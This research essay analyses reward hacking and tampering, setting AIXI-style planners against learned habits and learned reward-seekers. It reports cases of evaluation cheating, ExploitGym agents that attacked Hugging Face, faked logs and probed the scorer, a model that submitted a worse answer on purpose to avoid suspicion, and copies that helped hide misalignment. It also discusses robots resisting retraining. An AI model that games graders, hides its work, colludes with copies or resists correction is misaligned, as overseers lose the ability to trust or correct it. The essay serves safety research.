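METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, found cheating while estimating models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model tested with METR's standard set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some cases GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

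The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores the attempts with cheating. If it counts them as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide because no data remain for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

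In both kinds of example, the model did not alter how it was scored, so this is reward hacking and not tampering. METR observed the behavior during an evaluation rather than training, so the score never became a reward. AIXI would have no reason to raise such a score. A policy that had learned to search for hidden answers would keep searching whether or not it was being trained, and so would a reward-seeker that thought its actions might still affect its reward.

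Misreading the instructions doesn't seem to be why the models cheat. In an earlier progress report, METR (2025) described monitoring the reasoning of AI systems during its tests, and concluded that the systems knew users didn't want them to cheat and did it anyway. The other two explanations remain possible, since people also keep up habits that they know others dislike.

METR adds that the prompts and the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate could differ under other prompts or wording. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

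METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. An agent that planned far ahead for its reward would have reason not to cheat so visibly. But OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it may worry more if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

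### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Each agent had to bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

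Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to work out why. The first two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

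Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't submit these flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag illegitimately. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the flags would have passed.

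The agents spent the following days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. They looked for ways to swap the impossible programs for easier ones, interfere with the scorer, and falsify the record of their actions. This led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other runs and learn from them how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons. Of the 100, 97 agents cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited finding a solution or the records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. The investigators used AI agents to sort the reasons, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, and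 they had no time to check the results carefully. They warn that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart.

OpenAI emphasizes the search for answers more than Wijk and colleagues do. It first said on July 21 that the models had been after the test solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. Its August report still describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The difference matters because, of the two motives, only studying the scorer in order to fool it is a step towards tampering. Wijk and colleagues' account is more convincing, because the agents already had correct flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

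The agents had limited success at tampering. At least 96 of the records, over 7%, contained outputs the agents had faked, but every fake the investigators noticed was a small and obvious test. The agents found no general way to get past the scorer during the period investigated.

According to OpenAI, training had rewarded similar acts. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a program that it could test but not read. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set a time, but its interface gave it no way to do so. It gained control of the machine, changed the time, and again received a reward. Cheating of this kind and probing of the surrounding systems both became more common over the training runs behind the incident. In rare cases, the agents also learned to leave each other messages through improvised channels.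 Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine how the behavior arose in training, so nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this account.

Habit therefore explains much of what the agents did, including the probing, the messages and the refusal to give up on an impossible task. It doesn't easily explain why they didn't submit a working flag. A habit of submitting any answer they found would have led them to submit it, and they would have passed. A false belief about the scorer stopped them. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an improperly obtained flag, warned newcomers not to look, and searched for ways to erase the evidence.

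The planted documents in the o3 experiment were meant to reveal this kind of dependence on beliefs about the grader, which appeared here without any planted documents. An obedient agent would also have held the flag back, because the instructions said that agents would fail if they used any other route. But it would not have faked its records, which makes this the strongest sign of a learned reward-seeker in any of these cases.

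Some of this behavior also resembles AIXI. The agents treated the scorer as an unknown part of their environment and ran experiments to learn how it worked, as Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced agent to do. But those experiments were often ruinous for the agent that ran them. Agents that had little of their budget left, or thought they were poisoned, agreed to break their own tasks or end their own runs so that others could learn something. One that still had a very large budget hesitated to lose its chance, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

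AIXI might accept that argument from an agent with nothing left to gain, but it would have no reason to prefer the sacrifice, since it adds up only its own rewards. According to Wijk and colleagues, many agents knowingly gave up some chance of success to help their peers. A policy that wants reward for every copy of itself might do this, and so might one that had simply learned to cooperate. The records are consistent with both explanations. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool and thinks the habit spread from there.

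The agents showed little interest in reward beyond the test. In two-thirds of the sample, they wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, which could be useful for almost any purpose, but their stated reasons for joining mostly concerned the scorer, the tasks or the other agents. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. They made no effort to disguise their written reasoning, though a scorer with the full record could have read it. A planner with AIXI's concern for future reward would have seen OpenAI's staff, who could end every run at once, as the main danger. Wijk and colleagues caution that their search could have missed a few serious cases of deception.

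The behavior also depended heavily on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. Those instructions would restrain AIXI only if they changed the reward it expected. They could restrain a habit by making the situation unlike the one in which the habit formed, and a reward-seeker by changing what it thinks the grader wants.

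## Does greater capability bring a learned policy closer to AIXI?

None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved quite like AIXI, but networks could still come closer to it as they improve. *Announcing AIXI Labs*, which introduced a research group in July 2026, says that reinforcement learning agents that keep learning over long horizons "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. The group concedes that the claim needs more rigor and that it isn't sure how, or how closely, such agents would converge.

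A commenter on the announcement distinguished two interpretations of the claim. The commenter found it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the systems companies build with popular training methods will do so.

### An agent that predicts itself

The best support for the first version is an agent called Self-AIXI. AIXI works out the best action for every future it can foresee, and starts again at the next step. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, show that an agent can drop nearly all of this planning and, under certain conditions, still end up performing as well. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions instead of optimizing them:

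next action = the *a* with the highest *Q*(*ha*)

*Q*(*ha*) = Σₒ ξ(*o* | *ha*) · (*r* + γ · *V*(*hao*))

*V*(*h*) = Σₐ ζ(*a* | *h*) · *Q*(*ha*)

As in AIXI, ξ predicts percepts, and γ is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. Self-AIXI adds ζ ("zeta"), a weighted mixture of policies that predicts the agent's own actions. AIXI's formula takes a maximum over later actions, while Self-AIXI's takes a maximum only over the action it is about to take and averages over the later actions it expects to take. After the agent acts, the policies that gave that action a high probability gain weight in ζ. Because each choice is at least as good as the behavior ζ predicted, this update improves the predictions along with the behavior.

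Suppose the tidying robot's button is on a high shelf, and the robot knows what the button does. Tidying gives a reward of 0.3 per step. Climbing onto a stool gives 0, and pressing the button from there gives 1. Over two steps, ignoring γ, AIXI climbs because the stool yields 1 and tidying yields 0.6. Self-AIXI multiplies the 1 by the probability that it would press the button once on the stool. If this probability is 10% under ζ, climbing is worth 0.1 and the robot keeps tidying. If the person then lifts the robot onto the stool, pressing the button is the best single action available, so the robot presses it, and the probability under ζ rises. Once it passes 60%, the robot climbs by itself.

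But if nobody ever lifts it, ζ may go on predicting that the robot wouldn't press, and the robot never learns otherwise. The proof excludes such cases by requiring the agent to be "sensible off-policy". This means that after an action the agent wouldn't normally take, the gap between its predicted behavior and the best behavior must stay below 1/γ times the average gap after the actions it does take. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases.

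The theorem also requires that ξ include the true environment and that ζ include Self-AIXI's own policy. The second requirement is circular, because the policy itself depends on ζ. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be met. The paper uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that programs can consult about the behavior of programs, including their own, to construct a self-predictive agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. A computer could approximate this agent ever more closely, but there would be no way to tell how close it had come.

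If the conditions hold, the gap between the best achievable value and the value of Self-AIXI's policy shrinks to zero on average. Both values are calculated using ξ, the agent's beliefs. For the actual rewards to match AIXI's, ξ must also become accurate about what would happen under AIXI's policy, which Self-AIXI hasn't been following.

Catt and colleagues also compared small approximations of the two agents in five simple games. The self-predicting version did better in three and about equally well in two, though each agent had only one run per game. That version still used tree search, and its self-model chose the moves in the simulated futures. The experiment suggests that learning can help search, but it doesn't test whether learning can replace search.

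The Self-AIXI theorem gives good reason to think that a learned policy can resemble AIXI without planning. It doesn't show that policy-gradient training leads to AIXI, because Self-AIXI chooses actions by expected reward from its first step. The proof requires *r* to be bounded but doesn't depend on what *r* measures, so if *r* scored the trash in a bin, the same argument would give an agent that approaches an ideal trash collector.

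### Researchers keep what scores well

According to one reply to Turner's essay, the pressure towards AIXI could come from reinforcement learning researchers, who are trying to build systems that get a lot of reward. They drop methods that score badly and refine the ones that score well, so the field might end up selecting for reward maximizers even if no single training run does.

The reply's author predicted that a policy trained with Dreamer to find cheese in a maze would look more like a reward maximizer than the one Langosco and colleagues had trained. Dreamer learns a model of its environment, and its developers had pushed hard for performance, while Langosco and colleagues only needed a policy good enough to study. Turner had considered this pressure for performance and thought it probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. Neither reported a test.

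Turner's point about correlation applies here too. If a benchmark keeps the reward button out of reach, a method that produces cheese-seeking policies can score as well as one that produces reward-seeking policies. A researcher who found a robot pressing its own reward button would probably call it a bug and fix it. The commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement similarly argues that developers use reward to signal what they want. They have settled on pretraining followed by training in short episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel, partly because the signal works there, and they would have reason to move to longer horizons only if it still worked.

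This argument assumes that developers notice when the signal fails, but sometimes they don't. OpenAI reports that in the training behind the Hugging Face attack, agents broke into machines and received reward for it.

Researchers favor systems that learn quickly and cope with unfamiliar tasks, and good world models and planning help with both. But the pursuit of better performance hasn't always led researchers to methods that plan. In the mid-2010s, some of the most admired results came from programs such as AlphaGo, which searched through possible moves, and many people expected advanced AI to work the same way. Developers later trained the leading language models with variants of policy gradient, a family of methods that dates back to at least 1992.

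Gwern regards model-free methods as a fallback for when nothing smarter is available, and he mocked the idea that very capable systems wouldn't plan or search. Today's reasoning models are evidence for his view of planning, since they can compare several approaches in writing before they act, but a system that plans still needs some criterion for ranking its plans.

### What the search is looking for

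Turner's claim that AIXI isn't the limiting form of any real system trained by reinforcement learning depends largely on the answer to this question. He agrees that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit run-time search on an explicit reward criterion. He suspects the key factor is how much of the computation goes into run-time search, which gives us a test to apply to particular systems.

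AIXI passes completely, since all of its choices come from searching for reward.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is a disputed case. It looks ahead through possible moves, and where it stops, a neural network trained on earlier games estimates who will win. Turner argues that the combined system needn't optimize reward, because the network may have learned to value something that merely accompanied winning, such as capturing pieces. Gwern replies that enough search corrects such errors, because as the program looks further ahead, more lines of play reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. He compares the network to a cache that saves the search some work. He also points out that programs of this kind don't play as if they valued captured pieces for their own sake. They give up pieces or territory when ahead, to make the win safer, and take big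 risks when behind.

The deeper the robot searches, the less its network matters. Suppose the robot scores a plan by adding up the rewards it predicts for the next *n* steps, then adding a network's estimate of everything later. If reward arrives at a steady rate and each step of delay reduces its value by 1%, the rewards predicted for those *n* steps make up 1 − 0.99^*n* of the total, which is about 5% for 5 steps, 39% for 50 and 99% for 500. A shallow search therefore mostly follows what the network has learned to value, as Turner says, while a deep one follows the predicted rewards, as Gwern says. Searching deeper could move the robot from the first case to the second with no change to its network.

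Even a perfect search wouldn't lead a Go program to tamper with its reward, because its model contains only the board. A robot in an office would have to learn its model, including how to predict reward. If it had received reward only for binning trash, it might predict a reward of either 1 or 0 for pressing the button, an ambiguity Cohen and colleagues describe. With a deeper search, the robot would act on whichever prediction it had learned until experience corrected it.

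A language model that reasons before acting is harder to classify. It may do a lot of computation at run time and compare several plans, but no line of code ranks those plans by reward. The criterion has to come from the model's reasoning, and might be the user's instructions, a test suite or, as in the Hugging Face attack, a guess about the grader. The same model might therefore come close to passing Turner's test on one task and fail it on another. If its developers instead had it write a hundred answers and used a reward model to pick the best, the whole system would be searching by explicit reward, though the network itself would be unchanged.

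| System | Search while acting | What ranks the options |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Every step up to its horizon | Reward |
| Self-AIXI | One step | Reward |
| Tree search with a value network | Many steps | The true result where the search reaches it, a learned estimate elsewhere |
| Reasoning language model | Varies with the task | Whatever its reasoning supplies |
| Robot trained with REINFORCE | None built in | Nothing explicit |

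Self-AIXI shows a weakness in judging systems by how much they search. By that test it belongs with the learned policies, yet it can approach AIXI's performance. It uses reward to choose actions in its one step of search, and it relies on predictions of its own behavior where AIXI plans. The criterion for choosing actions therefore matters more than the amount of search, and a system can search more without changing that criterion.

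### Which AIXI?

Even a proof that trained systems converge to AIXI would leave much of their behavior undetermined, because AIXI's behavior depends on its prior, the weights it gives to possible environments before seeing any evidence. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can make AIXI "misbehave drastically". They start with any policy that a computer could run, such as "bin trash and never touch the button". They imagine an environment that behaves as the ordinary mixture ξ predicts while the agent follows this policy, but sends the agent to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, the first time it departs from the policy.

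The *dogmatic prior* gives the environment with hell in it a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and gives ξ the remaining ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.1, the weights are about 91% and 9%. Departing from the policy can then earn an average reward of at most 0.09 per step, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. While AIXI follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same percepts, so it never gets evidence against hell. An AIXI with this prior would walk past the button every day, much like a robot with a learned habit of collecting trash.

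For any policy, there is a prior that makes an AIXI with a finite lifetime follow it. The prior matters less when a program only predicts a computable sequence, because changing the programming language that defines the prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant. But AIXI's choices determine what evidence it sees, so a bad prior can keep it from ever seeing evidence that the prior is bad.

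The dogmatic prior is contrived, and the proof doesn't show that more natural priors behave this way. But a trained network has an inductive bias too, which comes from its design and training data, and two equally capable networks could have different biases. To predict what a system resembling AIXI would do about its button, we would also have to know its prior.

The same weakness affects AIXI's exploration. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes Inq, an agent that does better in this respect. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in, and its value approaches the best possible in every computable environment as long as its horizon is bounded. But Catt and colleagues note that any agent meeting such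 a strict standard is also certain to die eventually. An agent that got better at exploring might come to resemble Inq more than AIXI, and it isn't obvious that it would be more capable overall.

### A player outside the game

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and never has to think about himself. Every real AI system is in the position of their other character, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same parts and can alter herself.

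Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. This assumption is false for a network in training whenever a reward changes its weights. Because AIXI plans as if it will always choose by the same rule, it can't reason, as Turner's trash-loving robot does, that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer cares about trash. A network that understood its own training better would be less like AIXI in this respect.

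Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct repair, an agent called joint AIXI that expects its own actions to follow the same kinds of rules as its percepts. They prove that it can fail to learn a very simple environment in which the reward repeats the agent's last action. The proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever pick such a sequence itself. They prefer a version of AIXI built on reflective oracles, but it still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

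*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes that contain them. Their predictions converge to the truth if their beliefs satisfy the grain-of-truth property, which roughly means giving the truth some probability from the start. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. That could give it a reason to cooperate with copies of itself, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. AIXI can't have this reason to cooperate because it is separate from its environment.

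### What greater capability adds

Greater capability probably brings better models of the world, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. A robot that knows its office well enough to do difficult jobs there will probably know about the button and what it does. Greater capability also probably brings longer plans, because people want systems that can finish long jobs. But a system can plan a long job without caring about reward far into the future. A robot might plan a month of renovations for a single score at the end and have no interest in the score for the month after.

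Greater capability doesn't by itself make a system value reward. AIXI and Self-AIXI value reward only because their formulas contain it. A learned policy might come to value reward through varied training with imperfect graders. The same training can also make the policy more capable, so capability and reward-seeking may rise together without either causing the other, as they seem to have done in the o3 checkpoints. A developer who improved the graders might then get the capability with less reward-seeking.

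A capable system could also seize its reward channel without valuing reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that agents like Self-AIXI seek power partly to secure future reward and partly because they are driven to keep many options open. The robot in Pope's remark wants control of the button only to protect its values. It would take the button, as AIXI would, but would have no reason to press it.

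## What each model implies for preventing tampering

Keeping the reward button in a locked room may keep a robot from forming a habit of pressing it, but an agent that plans may look for the key. The right precaution therefore depends on why the robot would press the button. The table shows how each view predicts the tidying robot would behave in five situations.

| Situation | Plans like AIXI | Acts from habit | Has learned to seek reward |
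|---|---|---|---|
| The button is within reach, but the robot never pressed it in training | Tries it if the possible gain is worth the lost time, and keeps pressing if it works | Walks past, because no update has strengthened pressing | Presses if it infers that a press would count as reward |
| The robot once pressed it by accident | Presses again, because the accident was evidence that pressing pays | Becomes slightly more likely to press, but needs more accidents to form a habit | Presses again unless it expects its grader to object |
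| The robot has read what the button does | Presses if it believes what it read | Walks past, because knowing a fact doesn't strengthen a habit | Presses if it wants the signal, but not if it wants the person's approval |
| Rewards stop at deployment | Looks for a way to start them again | Carries on tidying | Carries on while it thinks someone may be scoring it, and is hard to predict after that |
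| People plan to change what they reward | Interferes if it expects the change to cost it reward within its horizon | Carries on tidying until new rewards retrain it | Switches to the new task, but may resist if it was earning reward to protect another goal |

The predictions for the learned reward-seeker are the least certain, because they depend on what the robot takes reward to be and whether it thinks anyone is watching. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a grader, so a robot under a camera may behave just as it did in training. They point out that without a grader, the approval the model was pursuing is undefined, and nothing makes it behave as its developers want.

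### One act, three motives

Suppose the person comes back from lunch and finds that the robot has shut the button in a cupboard. The robot may want to press it undisturbed, or it may have a habit of clearing small objects off desks. It may also care about clean floors, understand that button presses change its weights, and want to stop anyone from retraining it. Quintin Pope was referring to this last motive when he said that an AI indifferent to reward would probably still want control of the button.

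The person could investigate why the robot hides the button by telling it that training is over and that the button still sends a reward but no longer changes any weights. A robot that was protecting its values now has no reason to hide the button, but one that wants reward still does. The person could then say that the button is disconnected. A robot that wants reward loses interest in the button, while one with a habit of clearing desks still puts it in the cupboard.

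The robot has to believe these announcements, but a capable model may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which a model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it thought graders would reward that choice.

The remedy depends on the robot's motive. Retraining can remove a desk-clearing habit, but a robot that is protecting its values will resist retraining.

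### Changing what a planner can gain

Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI would take control of its reward if any available plan let it. Barriers only make such plans harder to carry out, so the proposed remedies try to remove the agent's reason to pursue them. Everitt and colleagues suggest having the agent score plans by its present reward function. Cohen and colleagues discuss several other approaches, including shortsightedness, risk aversion and imitation of people, and raise concerns about each. Cohen and Hutter helped develop detailed designs for a shortsighted agent and a cautious one.

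*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* introduces a shortsighted agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0. BoMAI maximizes reward in the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are final, so it would gain nothing by taking over the world, even if it knew exactly how.

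The design has a gap because BoMAI has to learn how its world works. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than the number the operator types. If nobody has altered the memory, the two hypotheses have predicted the same rewards. Under the memory hypothesis, BoMAI might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the memory.

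BoMAI's designers therefore chose a prior that penalizes such hypotheses. Its models of the world may use unlimited memory between episodes, but a model loses weight for every memory cell it uses during an episode. A model that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. If each cell halves a model's weight and tracking the outside world takes 20 extra cells, the model that does so starts with about a millionth of the other's weight, other things being equal. That ratio stays the same as long as both models predict equally well.

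The paper proves three results about the long run. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses BoMAI's actions in some episodes so that BoMAI can learn from them. BoMAI calls on the mentor less and less. If the memory penalty is harsh enough, BoMAI will probably, from some point on, use only models in which an episode's rewards don't depend on anything BoMAI's actions cause outside the room.

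These results assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities BoMAI considers, that tracking the outside world takes more memory, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The paper's evidence for the memory assumption comes from a public leaderboard, where agents that performed above the median used more memory in larger environments. This is weak support for a claim about models of the whole world. BoMAI also needs far more computation than any computer can provide, and the proofs don't cover the period before it settles on harmless models.

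The room doesn't protect the operator from BoMAI. Since the operator decides the reward, BoMAI has a reason to be convincing whether or not it is right, and it could threaten to cause damage outside. The paper argues that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat a threat by going home and doing nothing. This defense is weaker against persuasion, because an operator who believes in a bad plan will want to carry it out. To guard against that, the paper suggests using a later episode to ask BoMAI for the best argument against its own proposal.

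*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a cautious agent that can act in the world without a sealed room but avoids doing things that have never happened before. The agent weighs models of the world much as AIXI does. It takes its most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, then picks the plan whose worst result among those models is best.

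Suppose the robot has two models of the office. The first, with 90% of the weight, predicts a reward of 1 per step after the robot presses the button and 0.5 per step for tidying. The second, with 10%, also predicts 0.5 per step for tidying, but predicts a reward of 0 forever after a press. AIXI takes the weighted average, which is 0.9 for pressing and 0.5 for tidying, so it presses. A pessimistic agent with β at 80% also presses, because the first model alone has more than 80% of the weight. With β at 95%, the agent has to consider both models. Its worst-case reward per step is then 0 for pressing and 0.5 for tidying, so it tidies.

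This reasoning works for events that nobody thought to forbid. Take any event that a program within the agent's limits could detect from the record of what the agent has seen and done. Some model then matches the true world until the event happens and predicts a reward of 0 from then on. Let *w* be the weight that this model has at the start. Cohen and Hutter's theorem implies that

chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time ≤ (1 − β)/*w*

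If *w* is one in a million, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of at least 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest improving the odds by letting a mentor act for a long time first, so that the true world gains weight.

As with BoMAI, the pessimistic agent's reward eventually at least matches its mentor's, and the chance that it asks for help falls to 0. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent comes to choose the better action more than half the time.

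The bound applies only to what the agent does on its own, so people have to trust the mentor not to cause the event. An accident also weakens the protection. If the robot bumps its button and keeps receiving rewards, the model that predicted disaster at the first press is false. A model that predicts disaster at the second press still fits the evidence, but it takes longer to describe, so it probably has less weight. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and nobody could run the agent in a realistic setting.

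BoMAI and the pessimistic agent are safe because of their formulas, which a trained network may not follow. Developers can train a network on short episodes, but they can't specify how far ahead it will care about reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that shortsightedness should rule out some kinds of deception, because an agent that cares only about the present has no reason to give up reward now for more later. But it also warns that training might produce a deceptive agent. Such an agent in BoMAI's room might use its text output to prepare for what happens after the operator leaves.

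### Controlling what gets reinforced

If the robot acts from habit, its developers can do a lot by keeping the button out of reach while it explores. The robot that began by pressing once in a hundred episodes came to press most of the time because each press earned 10. If the same button does nothing, the average reward at the start is 0.6, and the push on the logit for pressing is

0.01 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.006

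With the working button, the push was +0.093. A dead button therefore trains the robot away from pressing, while a button in a locked room gives it no training for or against pressing.

That lesson may not last if the robot is a reward-seeker. The robot could learn only that this button doesn't work, and try it again after reading that someone has reconnected it. AIXI would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence.

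Turner advised keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict what pressing the button would do, because a robot that cares about trash would then refuse to press it. But a robot that ranks its options by reward becomes dangerous at that point, because it can predict that pressing the button will bring reward. Developers would therefore need evidence about what the robot values before giving it access to the button.

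Developers also have to look at how a policy earned its rewards. OpenAI's agents had received reward for breaking into machines, and the score alone wouldn't have shown this. When developers find such an episode, they can leave it out of the update so that it doesn't reinforce the behavior. Decoupled approval and inoculation prompting are other ways to change what a policy learns from an update.

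Most of these fixes depend on somebody noticing the problem. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method for cases in which nobody does. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come later, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. This approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results.

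Suppose the robot can hang a photograph of a clean floor in front of its overseer's camera and collect easy rewards afterwards. Ordinary training gives hanging the photograph some of the credit for those rewards. Under MONA, hanging the photograph earns nothing at that step, and an overseer who sees no use in it gives no approval, even without recognizing it as tampering.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar case in a small grid, where an agent could block a camera and then score twice. Ordinary training produced this behavior and MONA didn't. They also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to write tests for a program and then write the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA but did much worse on a separate set of good tests.

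MONA doesn't stop a robot from pressing a button that gives immediate reward, because that takes only one step. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, and if approval depends on how things turned out, multi-step tampering can return. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model with a character of its own might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged. MONA may also reduce performance, since the model won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose failures do limited damage.

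### Grading a reward-seeker

If training can teach a network to think about its grader, the grader's mistakes first lead training to reward that thinking and then give the network something to exploit. Suppose the robot bins 100 pieces of trash a day, and the person misses ten that are out of sight. A robot that just tidies gets 90 presses. A robot that works out where the person is looking, and bins trash only there, gets 100. With a grader that counts every piece, both get 100, and training no longer favors the robot that thinks about the grader.

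But an accurate grader can't remove reward-seeking that already exists, since a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly also gets 100 presses. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalizing bad behavior may teach the reward-seeker only what the grader checks in that setting. They cite preliminary support from Schoen and colleagues (2025), whose alignment training generalized to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

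Closer checking can also encourage concealment. Højmark and colleagues mention an incident from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Developers therefore need to know what the model does when it believes nobody is grading it. They could leave the robot in a dirty room, tell it that nobody will score the job, and inspect the floor later. But the robot may reasonably doubt this, since somebody will in fact look. Planting contrasting beliefs in two copies of the robot could help. One copy would read documents in which people score every job in the east wing, and the other would read that nobody ever scores those jobs. If only the first copy tidies the east wing, its good behavior depends on the grader. If both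 tidy it, the result is encouraging, but the documents may have failed to change the second copy's beliefs.

These precautions do less against a planner like AIXI, which will still take the button if it expects more reward from doing so, however carefully the person uses the button. Accurate grading helps if the robot acts from habit, but the robot can still learn the wrong habit, like the one that learned to carry trash to the window.

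### Precautions that help in every case

Keeping the reward mechanism out of reach helps whichever model is right, provided that developers do it in deployment as well as in training. It keeps a habit of tampering from forming, and it leaves a planner or a reward-seeker with fewer ways to get at the reward. The protection has to be much stronger against a planner, because a planner needs only one route that works, while a system that acts on habit is fairly safe if it almost never reaches the mechanism.

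Developers can also have the episode end with no further reward whenever tampering is detected, as BoMAI's does when the door opens. A habit of tampering then gets little reinforcement, and a system that compares outcomes has a reason to avoid tampering. But a system that can disable the detector gets the reward without the penalty, so the detector needs the same protection as the button, along with a second record of the work that the system can't alter. In the office, somebody could count the trash in the bin each evening and leave the day's rewards out of training if the numbers don't match.

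MONA's restriction also helps under all three views, although it doesn't fully prevent tampering under any of them. It gives a planner that adopts the training objective no reason to prepare for later tampering, keeps the preparatory steps from becoming habits, and gives a reward-seeker less practice at earning reward through such steps.

Finally, developers should make sure that they can change the reward or switch the system off before they give it the means to stop them. Otherwise, they may find out too late that it resists. AIXI would resist if it expected to lose reward, and so would a system that wanted to protect its values. If the system only acts from habit, it won't resist, and the precaution does little harm.
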